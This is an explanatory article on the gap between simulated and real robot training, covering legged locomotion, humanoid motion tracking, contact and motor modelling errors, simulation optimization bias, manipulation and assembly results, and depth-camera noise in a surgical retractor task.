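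The student learned a reflex that nobody had programmed. When a front foot hit a 16.8-centimetre step, the robot lifted that foot higher on the next swing, up to 22.5 centimetres compared with about 13 on flat ground. Lee and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct the terrain from the student's internal signals. After the collision, the reconstruction showed higher ground in front of the foot, so the history of joint readings carried information about the terrain.

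In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave ANYmal a view of the ground as well. The teacher received exact terrain heights, while the student received a map to which the simulator had added errors. The map had small errors in 60 per cent of practice attempts, large offsets in 30 per cent, and was little more than noise in the other 10 per cent. The student's network included a gate, a set of values that controls how much of the map's information gets through. From this training, the network learned to close the gate when the map disagreed with what the robot sensed through its legs.

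### Reading hidden conditions from half a second of motion

In *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) kept the privileged policy and trained an estimator to supply its missing input. They used the A1, a relatively cheap four-legged robot that weighs 12 kilograms.

Seventeen numbers described the hidden conditions: the mass and position of a load, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the height of the ground. An encoder compressed these into eight numbers, which a base policy used with the robot's own state to choose joint positions 100 times a second. Training the base policy and the encoder took 1.2 billion simulated steps, or about 139 days of robot time, and ran in about 24 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

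Nobody knows the 17 numbers on the real robot, so a second network, the adaptation module, uses the last half second of movements and commands to estimate the eight numbers the 17 were compressed into. This works because the difference between the movement a motor was commanded to make and the movement it made depends on the hidden conditions. In the sliding-block example, the start of the push revealed the friction, and a walking robot pushes on the ground in a similar way with every step.

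The module makes no attempt to recover the friction or the mass itself. Different hidden conditions can produce the same motion, as a heavy block and a rough table did, and the policy needs only enough to choose the right action. Kumar and colleagues tested this in simulation, under conditions slightly beyond the training range:

| Policy | Success rate in simulation |
|---|---|
| Base policy given the true conditions | 76.2% |
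| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| Randomized training, no estimate of the conditions | 62.4% |
| Estimating the 17 physical values directly | 56.5% |

Adaptation gains about 11 points over randomization alone and recovers most of the performance of a policy with perfect knowledge. On the real A1, the team compared the full system with the same base policy without its adaptation module. Both walked on an ordinary wooden floor. With more than 8 kilograms on its back, the robot without adaptation rarely fell but stopped moving forward, while the full system carried up to 12 kilograms, which is the robot's own weight and twice the heaviest load in training. Each indoor comparison used about five trials.

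### Why the ground is easy to simulate

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) asks why simulation works for walking but not for hammering a nail. His answer comes from Brian Machado, chief executive of the robotics company Bracket Bot: "the floor doesn't do anything." The floor stays still, but a hammer shifts in the hand with every change of grip, and a simulator has to get all those forces right.

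His example is weaker than the argument. It is a 2017 clip of a simulated hand that learned by trial and error to hold a hammer awkwardly. The clip shows that trial and error can lead to odd solutions, but not that a good solution would have failed on hardware.

The mechanics of walking support Machado more strongly. In steady walking, the upward force from the ground has to average out to the robot's weight, however hard or soft the ground is. A bad contact model can therefore get the timing of the force wrong, but not its average. A hand has no such constraint because it can squeeze an object with any force its motors allow.

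Errors in simulated friction also matter less as long as the feet grip, because a foot that does not slip moves the same way at a friction coefficient of 0.6 as at 0.9. Standing on a slope without slipping takes a coefficient of at least the tangent of the slope's angle, which is 0.18 for 10 degrees and 0.47 for 25 degrees. Walking takes somewhat more, because the feet also push the body forwards.

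Walking also gives the policy constant opportunities to correct its errors. Lee's ANYmal trotted at a basic rate of 1.25 strides per second, so a new pair of feet landed about every 0.4 seconds. If one step goes slightly wrong, the next can make up for it. A walker that stays on its feet is therefore close to the opposite of the simulation lemma's bad case, a robot that could not get up.

The sensors also help, because a simulator already computes joint angles and body rotation, and real instruments measure them well. Lee and colleagues call these instruments the most durable and reliable sensors on legged machines. A robot that walks blind, using only these sensors, therefore avoids most of the perception gap.

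Finally, walking involves few unknowns. Kumar and colleagues needed 17 numbers to describe the conditions, and 12 concerned the robot's own motors. The manufacturer's design file describes the rest of the robot. A robot hand, by contrast, has to handle a new shape, weight and surface with each object it picks up.

Walking is still difficult to simulate and train. Legged robots have complicated motors, so the ANYmal teams simulated them with a neural network trained on real motor data. Rewards can also cause problems. When Kumar and colleagues applied their full penalties for effort and jerky motion from the start of training, the robot learned to stand still. But that failure shows up in simulation, where it is easy to fix.

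### Mud, stairs and heavy loads

Mud tests the passive-floor explanation because it gives way, sticks to the feet and changes shape under them. Lee and colleagues trained in simulation only on rigid hills, steps and stairs, yet the student crossed moss, mud, snow, loose rubble and thick vegetation. It never failed in the forest tests, where an older hand-designed controller often fell. The robot walked at 0.34 metres per second on mud, compared with 0.45 on moss, and used about 60 per cent more mechanical energy for the same weight and distance.

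A walking robot doesn't have to bring the floor into a particular state, whereas a hammering robot has to get the nail into the wood. Walking can therefore tolerate quite a lot of variation in how the floor behaves. Mud that deforms differently from the simulator's ground leaves a foot in an unexpected place, much as slips and pushes did in training, and the policy can correct for that at the next step.

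Stairs show the limits of joint sensing, because a blind robot finds a step by hitting it. Miki and colleagues found that the blind controller's success rate dropped at a step height of 20 centimetres, where its front legs began to get stuck. With a terrain map, the robot reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres. It also walked twice as fast on flat ground, at 1.2 metres per second, since it no longer had to feel its way. Kumar's blind A1 got down a set of trail stairs in 70 per cent of attempts. Lee and colleagues say their own blind robot will walk off a cliff if commanded to.

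Adding a map brings back the perception gap. Snow returned no depth readings, a shiny metal floor looked like a trench, and overhanging branches looked like tall obstacles. The student had trained on deliberately corrupted maps, which prepared it for these errors. When Miki and colleagues covered the sensors completely, the robot bumped into the first stair, adjusted, and climbed both steps. It also completed a 2.2-kilometre hike in the Swiss Alps without a fall in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner estimates for a person. The team stopped it only to refit a shoe and change batteries.

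Simulators often store terrain as a grid of heights, which cannot represent a perfectly vertical face, so the simulated stairs had slightly sloping edges that the policy learned to use. Real stairs have no such slopes, and transfer was poor until the team built the simulated stairs out of boxes. The policy still had a weakness at narrow ledges, where a robot cannot see what lies behind the edge. Miki's policy acts as if the ground continues there, so the robot may step off.

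Lee and colleagues strapped a 10-kilogram load to ANYmal, nearly a quarter of the robot's weight, though they had never simulated a load in training. The robot still climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres, while the older controller could not climb any. A strapped load is an easy case because it changes the forces on the legs by a steady amount that the policy can detect.

Four-legged robots have since become much more agile. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) presents a single policy that takes a robot over stairs, hurdles, gaps and fallen branches, reaching up to 6 metres per second in drops from a height.

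### Walking and tumbling on two legs

A humanoid has a higher centre of mass than a four-legged robot and half as many feet, so smaller simulator errors can make it fall. The same training recipe still worked for humanoids. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* describes how the company trained its Figure 02 robot in 2025. Thousands of simulated copies with varied physical properties gathered years of practice in a few hours, and one network then ran on ten real robots without adjustment. Besides this randomization, Figure relied on a fast feedback loop that corrects the motors' force thousands of times a second. The company gives no success or failure rates, so it is unclear how reliably the method works.

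Other teams went beyond walking by changing the reward. Engineers used to write a new reward for every skill. Motion tracking instead rewards the robot for staying close to a recorded human movement, so the same reward can teach a dance or a sprint. Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) used this method in *BeyondMimic* to get a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, to do two cartwheels in a row and jump with a full turn. They randomized only friction, the joints' zero positions and the torso's centre of mass, and added random pushes. They attribute the small sim-to-real gap to accurate modelling and to avoiding too much randomization, which fits the finding that wide randomization ranges make policies overly cautious.

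Hard moments in a long recording needed extra practice. A policy that practised all parts of a three-minute dance equally often never learned the cartwheel, even after 30,000 training rounds. When the algorithm started more attempts just before the points where the robot tended to fail, the policy learned the whole dance in 8,000 rounds. Liao and colleagues then chose 29 demanding clips for the real robot. It occasionally failed when getting up from the ground, because the software that estimates its position assumes that only the feet touch the floor.

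Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SONIC*, scaled motion tracking up to 611 hours of human movement, which took 128 graphics processors a week. On 124 varied movements, the policy succeeded every time in simulation and 123 times on a real G1, with one attempt per movement. The position errors show where the gap remained:

| Part of the body | Average error in simulation | Average error on the robot |
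|---|---|---|
| Upper body | 21.8 mm | 22.2 mm |
| Feet | 29.0 mm | 53.7 mm |

The upper body, which moved through free air, followed the recordings almost as well as in simulation, but the error at the feet, which touch the ground, nearly doubled. Luo and colleagues had removed movements that need objects such as a staircase or a chair from the training data, so the policy had simple surroundings, but its feet were still five centimetres off on average.

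That error matters little on a flat floor and a good deal on a stepping stone. Several 2026 systems put humanoids on such terrain, using policies from simulation. The most extensive outdoor test is in *SSR* (2026), where the robot walked 1.3 kilometres in 40 minutes over stairs, platforms and grassy slopes. It also crossed movable pallets and a slippery trolley, which it had never met in training. *ParkourFormer* (2026), *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), *STEP* (2026) and *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour* (2026) give counts from courses of their own:

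| System | Terrain | Successes on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| *SSR* | Stairs, up and down | 40 of 40 |
| *ParkourFormer* | Long staircase | 16 of 20 |
| *ParkourFormer* | Hardest mix of stairs, gap and slope | 16 of 20 |
| *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion* | Stepping stones, stairs, gaps, beams | 37 of 40 |
| *STEP* | Stairs, platform, gap, stones, backward stairs | 98 of 100 |
| *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors* | Single obstacles | 29 of 30 |
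| *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors* | Several obstacles in a row | 4 of 5 |
| *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors* | Obstacle heights 1–3 cm outside the training range | 13 of 15 |

Each team built its own course, so the rows cannot be used to rank the systems. The samples are also small, and even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14 per cent. Both failures in *STEP* came at a 70-centimetre gap, where a robot in mid-air cannot take another step to correct itself.

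Success counts also depend on how a team defines success. In *Sample, Simulate, Select* (2026), a model generated movements from text descriptions, a simulator screened them, and a real G1 performed the 177 that passed. The robot was still standing at the end of every one, but it never left the ground in 15 of the 19 jumps. Similarly, *UniReLo* (2026) describes how some robots getting up after a fall reached their normal height with their feet so badly placed that they could not continue walking.

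Reliability drops further once the robot has to handle objects. Luo and colleagues connected their controller to a model that had learned from people operating the robot remotely. On tasks such as picking up a carrot or stepping on a pedal to open a bin, the robot succeeded in 60 to 95 per cent of 10 to 20 trials each. *HuGo* (2026) used a language model to write programs that steered the same controller through tasks that combine walking with moving objects. The best program for one task succeeded in 93.3 per cent of 15 real trials and the best for another in 66.7 per cent, both close to their results in simulation. Other programs that had done well in simulation succeeded less often on the robot, mainly because contact forces differed from the simulated ones and the controller followed slow walking commands even less reliably than in simulation.

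## Where simulated contact and motors go wrong

Unlike the ground under a walking robot, an object in a robot hand is much lighter than the hand and moves if the forces from the fingers are slightly off. The difference shows in *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023), which compared methods that simulators use to compute contact. According to Abuelsamen's account, the choice of method hardly changed how a simulated four-legged robot moved on flat ground and mattered only on rough, slippery terrain. With stacked cubes of very different weights, some of the same methods never reached a solution.

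### One time step with a contact in it

Rigid-body simulators treat objects as shapes that cannot bend. In *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) divide the simulation into three routines. One computes how objects would move without contact. Another, collision detection, finds pairs of shapes that overlap or nearly do, and returns the distance between them, the contact points and the direction in which the surfaces face each other. The last computes the contact forces and corrects the velocities.

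Take the one-kilogram block from the earlier example, on a table with friction 0.5 and a time step of 10 milliseconds. Without the table, gravity would give the block a downward speed of 9.8 centimetres per second within the step. The table has to cancel exactly that, which takes 9.81 newtons. If a gripper is lifting the block away, the table's force has to be zero, because a table can push but cannot pull. In its simplest form, this rule (the Signorini condition) reads

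$$0 \le f_n \;\perp\; v_n \ge 0,$$

where $f_n$ is the force pushing the two surfaces apart and $v_n$ is the speed at which they separate. Neither can be negative, and the sign $\perp$ means that at least one of them is zero.

Friction can be at most $\mu f_n$, here 4.9 newtons, which changes the block's sideways speed by up to 4.9 centimetres per second in one step. That is enough to stop a block drifting at 3 centimetres per second and make it stick, while a block sliding at 2.21 metres per second slows slightly and keeps sliding. The simulator must determine whether each contact sticks, slides or separates, and in a grasp each result depends on all the others.

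Solving the contact problem exactly is slow and sometimes impossible, so simulators approximate. PhysX, the engine behind much robot training on graphics processors, uses a simpler friction limit with flat sides. A common version caps friction separately along two directions, so a block moving diagonally can get up to 41 per cent too much friction. MuJoCo and Drake, another robotics simulator, solve a smoothed problem, which makes the table start to support a sliding object before the two touch. The gap between them is roughly the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed. For the block at 2.21 metres per second, that is 1.1 centimetres with a 10-millisecond step and 1.1 millimetres with a 1-millisecond step. A fingertip moving at a few centimetres per second is barely affected. Bullet, an engine that began in computer graphics, stops after a fixed number of attempts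 and may return an unfinished solution, according to *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021).

Simulated objects also end up inside each other. A block falling at one metre per second moves a centimetre in a 10-millisecond step, so an engine that checks for overlap only at the start of each step may find the block almost a centimetre deep in the table. Le Lidec and colleagues explain that removing the overlap completely requires extra collision checks, which take too long. Simulators usually push the objects apart at a small speed proportional to the depth of the overlap. Many also make contacts slightly springy, which keeps the calculation stable but lets a loaded object sink in. Abuelsamen points out that the depth then depends on a stiffness that somebody chose.

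### Small errors, different outcomes

Contact is abrupt in the real world too. Suppose a gripper holds a half-kilogram bottle between two fingers, each pressing with 5 newtons. At a friction coefficient of 0.5, the fingers can support 5 newtons, just above the bottle's weight of 4.9. At 0.4 they can support only 4, and the bottle slides down 23 centimetres in half a second. The same friction error made the sliding block overshoot by 12.5 centimetres, which a later push could correct, but the gripper has dropped the bottle. Squeezing harder works for a bottle but would crush a ripe tomato, and a reward that penalizes effort encourages the policy to squeeze no harder than is needed in simulation.

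Errors in shape or position can also cause failure once they pass a threshold. In *ConCent*, Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to drop a 40-millimetre block through a 42-millimetre square hole. A block 0.9 millimetres off centre fits, but one 1.1 millimetres off lands on the rim. Kim and colleagues note that hitting the edge shifts the block in the gripper too far for the attempt to recover.

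Simulated objects rarely have exactly the right shape because the fastest collision methods work only on convex shapes, which have no hollows. A mug wrapped in a single convex hull has no opening and no hole in its handle. Engineers can approximate these hollows by splitting the mug into several convex pieces. Even with a good shape, the contact points may be wrong near sharp edges. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight ways to generate contact points, none of which was right in every test.

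Grasping combines these difficulties. Abuelsamen describes a benchmark in which Erez and colleagues closed a simulated hand around a capsule and looked for the longest time step at which the hand still held it. Across four engines, that time step varied by a factor of 500, from milliseconds to tens of microseconds. Erez and colleagues wrote MuJoCo, the engine that did best, and used only simple shapes, so the ranking is less interesting than the spread.

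### Motors, gears and soft materials

A basic simulator gives each joint the torque, or turning force, that the policy requests, up to a fixed maximum. Real electric motors get weaker as they turn faster, because the rotation produces a voltage that works against the supply. For a simple direct-current motor, the highest available torque is

$$\tau_{\max} = \tau_0\left(\frac{V}{V_0} - \frac{\omega}{\omega_0}\right).$$

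Here $\tau_0$ is the torque at standstill and $\omega_0$ the top speed without load, both at the rated voltage $V_0$, while $V$ and $\omega$ are the actual voltage and speed. At half its top speed, the motor delivers half its standstill torque at the rated voltage, but only 40 per cent if several motors draw power at once and the voltage drops by a tenth.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Reality Gap*, list further errors in the joints of robot hands, including delays and backlash (slack between gear teeth). Small amounts of either matter. If a finger joint turns at 5 radians per second and responds 20 milliseconds late, the tip of a 10-centimetre finger is a centimetre from where it should be. One degree of backlash at the base of the same finger lets the tip move 1.7 millimetres, more than the room on either side of Kim's block. Most hands also lack torque sensors and measure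 only motor current, which doesn't directly give the fingertip force because an unknown share is lost in the gears. Zhao and colleagues measured how current relates to fingertip force on their 12-joint hand and trained with varied motor limits. The hand then gripped objects with a requested force and turned a cube without any training on real data.

The robot arm in *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity* (2022) always moved less than the policy commanded because its real joints had more friction and damping than the simulated ones. The team reduced but did not eliminate this error by enlarging the commands slightly and having the policy act once a second instead of twice, which gave the arm more time to finish each movement.

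Rigid-body simulators also leave out the softness of fingertips. A rubber fingertip flattens against an object, and the resulting contact patch resists twisting, which a single contact point cannot do. One of the methods in Abuelsamen's survey compensates by setting friction above its real value. *IPC-GraspSim* (2021) instead simulates the deforming pads of a two-fingered gripper, closing the jaws until the pads store a chosen amount of energy. The researchers still had to set that amount by hand, comparing the simulated pads with their silicone ones by eye.

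Soft objects are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, but *From Prediction to Action* (2026) describes a cable by 51 points along its length, and how those points move depends on the cable's stiffness and its friction with the table. The project's robot lets go of the cable after every action and looks at it again before choosing the next one, so each action starts from the cable's real shape rather than a predicted one.

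### Why the simulated score is too high

Training searches for whatever scores well, so it favours actions that the simulator overrates. Even if the simulator's errors are as often too low as too high, the policy that training finds will tend to look better in simulation than it is. Suppose a robot can grasp a mug in ten ways, each of which succeeds half the time in reality, and the simulator misjudges each success rate by a random amount, typically 10 percentage points in either direction. The estimates will average about 50 per cent, but the highest will be about 65 per cent, 15 points above that grasp's real success rate. With a thousand such grasps, the highest estimate would be about 82 per cent.

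*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives this effect the name simulation optimization bias and defines it for domain randomization:

$$b = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\pi}\hat{J}_n(\pi)\Big] - \max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi)\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

Here $\hat{J}_n(\pi)$ is the average score of policy $\pi$ in *n* randomly drawn simulators, and $J(\pi)$ is its score in any one of them. The bias is never negative, because a policy chosen for its results in a particular set of simulators scores well there partly by chance.

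Training on more simulators reduces this bias but doesn't correct errors they all share. If a physics engine lets fingers sink into objects, it does so at every friction value in the training range. Kim and colleagues say that reinforcement learning in simulation often exploits such unrealistic contacts, much as the evolved networks on the Khepera robot relied on noise that the real robot lacked.

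According to the appendix of D-Grasp, a 2022 method for training a simulated hand, a starting grasp with the fingers deep inside the object can raise the success rate. The object becomes tangled in the hand's surface and cannot fall, which counts as a secure grip in the simulator. Abuelsamen's survey, which quotes the appendix, also describes a paper that reported a 94 per cent success rate for handing over an object. That figure included attempts in which the simulator failed to resolve the collision and the object passed through the giver's hand.

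Testing in a different simulator can also expose inflated success rates. One project generated two-handed grasps that succeeded 54 per cent of the time in NVIDIA's Isaac Gym simulator. When a second team ran the same grasps in MuJoCo, about half as many held, and the simulated hands overlapped the objects by more than a centimetre. The second team had also lowered the friction, so the change of simulator does not explain the whole drop.

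This would be easy to check for, since a few lines of code can compute how deep a hand sinks. Yet Abuelsamen found that none of the 113 papers reported that depth as measured in the physics that trained the policy. Kim and colleagues try to prevent the exploitation by recording one real demonstration, reconstructing which parts touched and in what order, and rewarding the policy for producing the same sequence of contacts.

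### Picking, pouring and hanging on real tables

Recent results for everyday manipulation are much weaker than those for walking. In *AffordSim*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates demonstrations in simulation for 50 household tasks, using a motion planner to move the arm. They trained five policies to imitate 300 demonstrations per task and ran them on a real arm with no real training data. The best policy was π0.5, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. It averaged 25 per cent on four real tasks:

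| Task | Success in simulation (100 attempts) | Success on the real arm (10 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Put a banana on a plate | 93% | 40% |
| Put a cup on a shelf | 61% | 20% |
| Pour from a scoop into a bowl | 67% | 30% |
| Hang a mug on a rack | 34% | 10% |

The other four policies averaged between 0 and 23 per cent. Each task had ten attempts, so a single success is worth ten percentage points. The simulated tests also kept the background and lighting fixed, so physics is not the only difference between the two columns. The columns still show a large loss on every task. The policies were also already poor at the harder tasks in simulation, where the two strongest picked up the object at least 93 per cent of the time but mostly failed afterwards, when they had to line up one object with another.

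Li and colleagues also used the banana task to test what raised the real score. π0.5 succeeded once in ten attempts after training with fixed object positions, and five times after training with varied positions, lighting and backgrounds. Its success rate was 50 per cent when the training positions spanned 20 centimetres, twice the range used on the real table, and 30 per cent when the ranges matched. Changes unrelated to contact therefore affected the score a great deal, but the experiment cannot show how much contact errors lowered it, because the randomization left out friction and mass.

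Research on robot hands has moved away from simulation. The papers Abuelsamen reviewed from 2023 included 13 methods trained in simulation and 4 trained on human demonstrations. In 2024 the counts were 15 and 18, and in 2025 demonstrations accounted for 22 of 34 papers. Fashion may explain some of the shift, since large models that learn from demonstrations appeared in the same years.

*Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) shows how an error of a few millimetres can disrupt a grasp. The policy learned to pick up objects with a simulated rigid gripper, then ran on a real robot with either a rigid gripper or a compliant one, which has some give. With the table 6 millimetres higher than expected, the robot lifted the object in 36.7 per cent of trials with the rigid gripper and 63.3 per cent with the compliant one.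 The robot's safety system halted the arm in 53.3 per cent of the rigid trials and 16.7 per cent of the compliant ones.

Softness is difficult to simulate, but it makes the real robot less sensitive to the simulator's errors. As a rough calculation, suppose the arm resists displacement with a force of 5,000 newtons per metre. Pressing 6 millimetres too far then produces 30 newtons. Adding flexible fingers of 500 newtons per metre reduces the force to under 3 newtons. *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025) supports this. Its large inflatable robot hugged and lifted objects in 88 per cent of 25 real trials, compared with 94.1 per cent in simulation, and the team used no special techniques to help transfer. Objects slipped more often on the real robot, in 12 per cent of trials compared with 3.4 per cent in simulation.

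### Why assembly did better

Fitting parts together depends on touch more than almost any other task, yet it has produced some of the best transfer results. An influential early example was IndustReal (2023), a project on inserting pegs and meshing gears. Kim and colleagues attribute its success to a reward that measured how closely the part's surface matched its final position, and to training updates that took account of how far the simulated parts overlapped. The project also had exact design files for the parts and a goal known in advance. NVIDIA's public code for assembly tasks uses a similar safeguard, cutting the reward as the overlap nears a millimetre. In 2024, AutoMate extended simulation training to 100 different pairs of parts, and FORGE extended it to policies that search for the fit while staying below a force limit.

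Later systems needed less information or achieved tighter fits. The policy in *Blind Precise Assembly* (2026) used only the angles of the robot's joints and gripper, with no camera or force sensor. It pressed the peg against the surface and swept it around until it dropped into the hole. It succeeded in 173 of 237 real trials (73 per cent), and in 66 per cent of trials with a peg that had only half a millimetre of room on each side.

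*InsertAnything* (2026) adds force readings from the fingertips. Its policy trained on one simulated task with a hexagonal peg, then succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts across eight new real tasks, with gaps as small as 0.02 millimetres. The system in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Dynamic Compliance Tuning for Industrial Insertion* (2023) learned when to make the arm stiff and when to let it yield. It succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of attempts with gaps of 0.05 millimetres, and in 70 to 90 per cent with gaps of 0.02 millimetres, where the comparison methods failed most trials.

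These gaps are far smaller than the millimetre of overlap at which NVIDIA's code cuts the reward, and the 2023 system trained on looser fits than those of the real parts. Exact simulated contact therefore cannot explain why the policies succeeded. The search strategy that transferred works over a range of contact forces. The socket also helps, much as the ground helps a walking robot. It stays in place, its walls guide the peg, and the robot can try again if it misses. The tests made the task even easier. In *Blind Precise Assembly*, each trial began with the peg already in the gripper and touching the surface near the hole, whereas a household robot has to get that far by itself.

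### How much of the gap is contact?

Researchers often blame contact physics when manipulation fails to transfer, as Kim and colleagues do in the opening lines of *ConCent*. The mechanisms above make this plausible, but Abuelsamen concludes that most of the literature on the gap in robot hands names causes without measuring them. *MuJoCo Playground*, a paper on a training library, attributes failures on a low-cost hand to flexing parts and suggests more accurate collision shapes, but measures neither. *DeXtreme*, a paper on turning a cube in a robot hand, lists four possible causes, including a faulty thumb used in most trials, and does not test them separately.

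When the DeXtreme team replayed recordings of the real hand in the simulator, the fingers sank into the cube. Others often cite this as a failure of the contact model, but according to Abuelsamen, the recorded positions contained errors from the camera system that tracked the cube, so the fingers would have overlapped with it even in a perfect simulator.

Abuelsamen found that when researchers identified a cause, it was usually perception or actuation, though the survey supports this with examples rather than a count of cases and covers only hands with several fingers. The only result in the survey that links a measured modelling error to real success concerns dynamics. The hand whose simulator best matched recorded motion grasped an object in 8 of 10 attempts, while the worst match produced no successful grasps. Contact may still be a large cause that nobody has isolated, because it is harder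 to test. Engineers can easily move a camera or add a delay, but they cannot give a real table the simulator's friction.

*Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026) reports that a simulation-trained policy that relied on estimated object positions meshed real gears in 90 per cent of 20 trials. When the researchers moved the camera two centimetres sideways, leaving the gears, gripper and friction unchanged, the success rate fell to 10 per cent. Another policy fell from 90 to 35 per cent when they added a constant error of 2 newtons to the force sensor's readings. Although meshing gears depends on contact, both policies coped with the simulator's contact errors and failed in most trials only when their sensor data were wrong.

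## Where simulated cameras and touch sensors go wrong

The gear-meshing policy failed because the researchers had moved its camera by two centimetres, which engineers can measure and correct. Most other differences between simulated and real sensors vary with the light, the surface and the distance, so they are harder to notice and reproduce in simulation.

### Pictures and distances

A simulator produces an image by following each pixel's line of sight to the first surface and calculating a colour from the material and the lights. Many fast simulators treat the camera as a pinhole with no lens. Aljalbout and colleagues note that such images lack lens flare, colour fringes and the skew that appears when a moving camera reads out its rows of pixels one after another. Slower renderers trace light around the scene and reproduce shadows and reflections much better, but they still show only the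 objects and materials that someone has modelled.

For a depth map, the simulator simply records the exact distance to that surface. A real depth camera has to estimate it. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions and measures how far each point shifts between them. If the shift is $d$ pixels, the lenses are $b$ apart and the focal length is $f$ pixels, the distance is $z = fb/d$, and a small error $\Delta d$ in the shift causes an error of

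$$\Delta z \approx \frac{z^2}{fb}\,\Delta d.$$

The Intel RealSense D405, a small camera for robot wrists, has two lenses 18 millimetres apart and a focal length of about 450 pixels. A point 40 centimetres away shifts by about 20 pixels between the two lenses' images, and misjudging that shift by a quarter of a pixel changes the estimated distance by 5 millimetres. At 20 centimetres, the same mistake changes it by 1.2 millimetres. Many simulators add random noise of the same size at every distance, which is too much close up or too little further away.

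The camera also has to match the same point in both pictures. On a shiny surface it may match a reflection instead. Independent random noise averages out over a few frames, but this error lasts as long as the camera stays still. At the edge of an object, one lens captures a strip of background that the object hides from the other, so the camera can't measure distance there. For an object 40 centimetres away against a background at 50 centimetres, the strip is about four pixels wide.

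Engineers can add these errors to the simulator. *RealD²iff* (2025) does this with a generative model that turns clean simulated depth maps into noisy, realistic ones. Other engineers write rules for each kind of error, as a team at Harvard and Massachusetts General Hospital did for a surgical robot.

### Taking a retractor from a surgeon

A retractor is a metal hook or rake that holds tissue aside during an operation. In *SimRetract* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm takes the retractor from the surgeon's hand and has to keep the tissue where the surgeon put it. The team fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on 1,500 simulated demonstrations from a scripted program and no real ones. In 1,000 of the simulated demonstrations, the arm started from a deliberately disturbed position and recovered.

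The policy receives colour and depth images from a D405 camera on the robot's wrist, with everything except the retractor masked out. The renderer supplies this mask in simulation, and the image model SAM 3 produces it on the real robot from the prompt "metal rake". The policy also receives the joint positions and the direction in which the flat face of the shaft points, calculated from the depth image. For about 85 per cent of the training samples, the team corrupted these inputs with ragged mask edges, patches of leaked background, noise that grows with distance, and missing strips along edges.

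Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 50 simulated retractor positions. They then tested it on 50 real ones, which two surgeons had chosen on a draped model of an abdomen under operating-room lights. It grasped the retractor in 94 per cent of the simulated trials and 90 per cent of the real ones. In 78 per cent of the real trials, the tissue also stayed in place after the surgeon let go. They repeated both tests with parts of the system missing:

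| Version | Grasped in simulation | Grasped on the robot | Tissue stayed in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blanked-out inputs in training | 96% | 88% | 68% |
| Full system | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| No mask around the instrument | 88% | 22% | 12% |
| No smoothing of the approach | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| No straight final approach | 84% | 68% | 36% |
| No shaft direction | 84% | 76% | 58% |
| Half as many grasp positions | 82% | 58% | 18% |
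| No recovery demonstrations | 80% | 78% | 34% |

The version without a mask ranked third of eight in simulation but last on the robot. Its simulated score was only three trials out of 50 below the full system's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The policy had never learned to ignore its surroundings, but this did not show in simulation because the same generator produced the training and test scenes. Those scenes contained a simulated hand and a blob of tissue over the hook, but no abdomen, surgeon or operating room. In the real room, most of the image was new to the policy. It missed 39 of the 50 retractors, and in 29 of those misses the robot bumped into the retractor or the surgeon's hand before it began to grasp.

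The experiment shows that the surroundings mattered, but not that masking works better than randomization. The team varied the lighting in simulation but did not fill the scene with varied backgrounds, so the unmasked version had little chance to learn to ignore its surroundings. The simulated tests used the renderer's perfect mask, so only the real trials could reveal any mistakes by SAM 3.

### Giving the policy less to see

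A mask narrows the perception gap by removing the part of the image that differs most between simulation and reality, but it also removes the surgeon's hand and any other instruments. SimRetract avoids them only through what it learned from the demonstrations and has no separate collision detection. It also had trouble with some handle shapes. The robot succeeded in 80 per cent of its grasps on an unfamiliar retractor with a flat shaft, but in 58 per cent on one with a thick round handle. In 15 of the 21 misses on the round handle, the gripper closed before reaching it. The team suspects that the policy mistook the wider outline for a closer object.

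Depth images leave out colour, texture and lighting, which simulators imitate poorly. They suit tasks that depend on shape, such as walking over stairs, and fail when objects differ only in appearance. In *RoboRender* (Huang, Ai and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to pick the green marker out of three and put it in a bowl. A policy that saw only depth succeeded in 30 per cent of attempts, about as often as if it had picked a marker at random, while a policy trained on realistic colour images succeeded in 70 per cent. When the task was to pick up a radio, the depth policy succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts and the colour policy in 70 per cent. Colour matters less in that task, so the failures may be partly due to errors in the depth images, which a neural network estimated from ordinary camera images.

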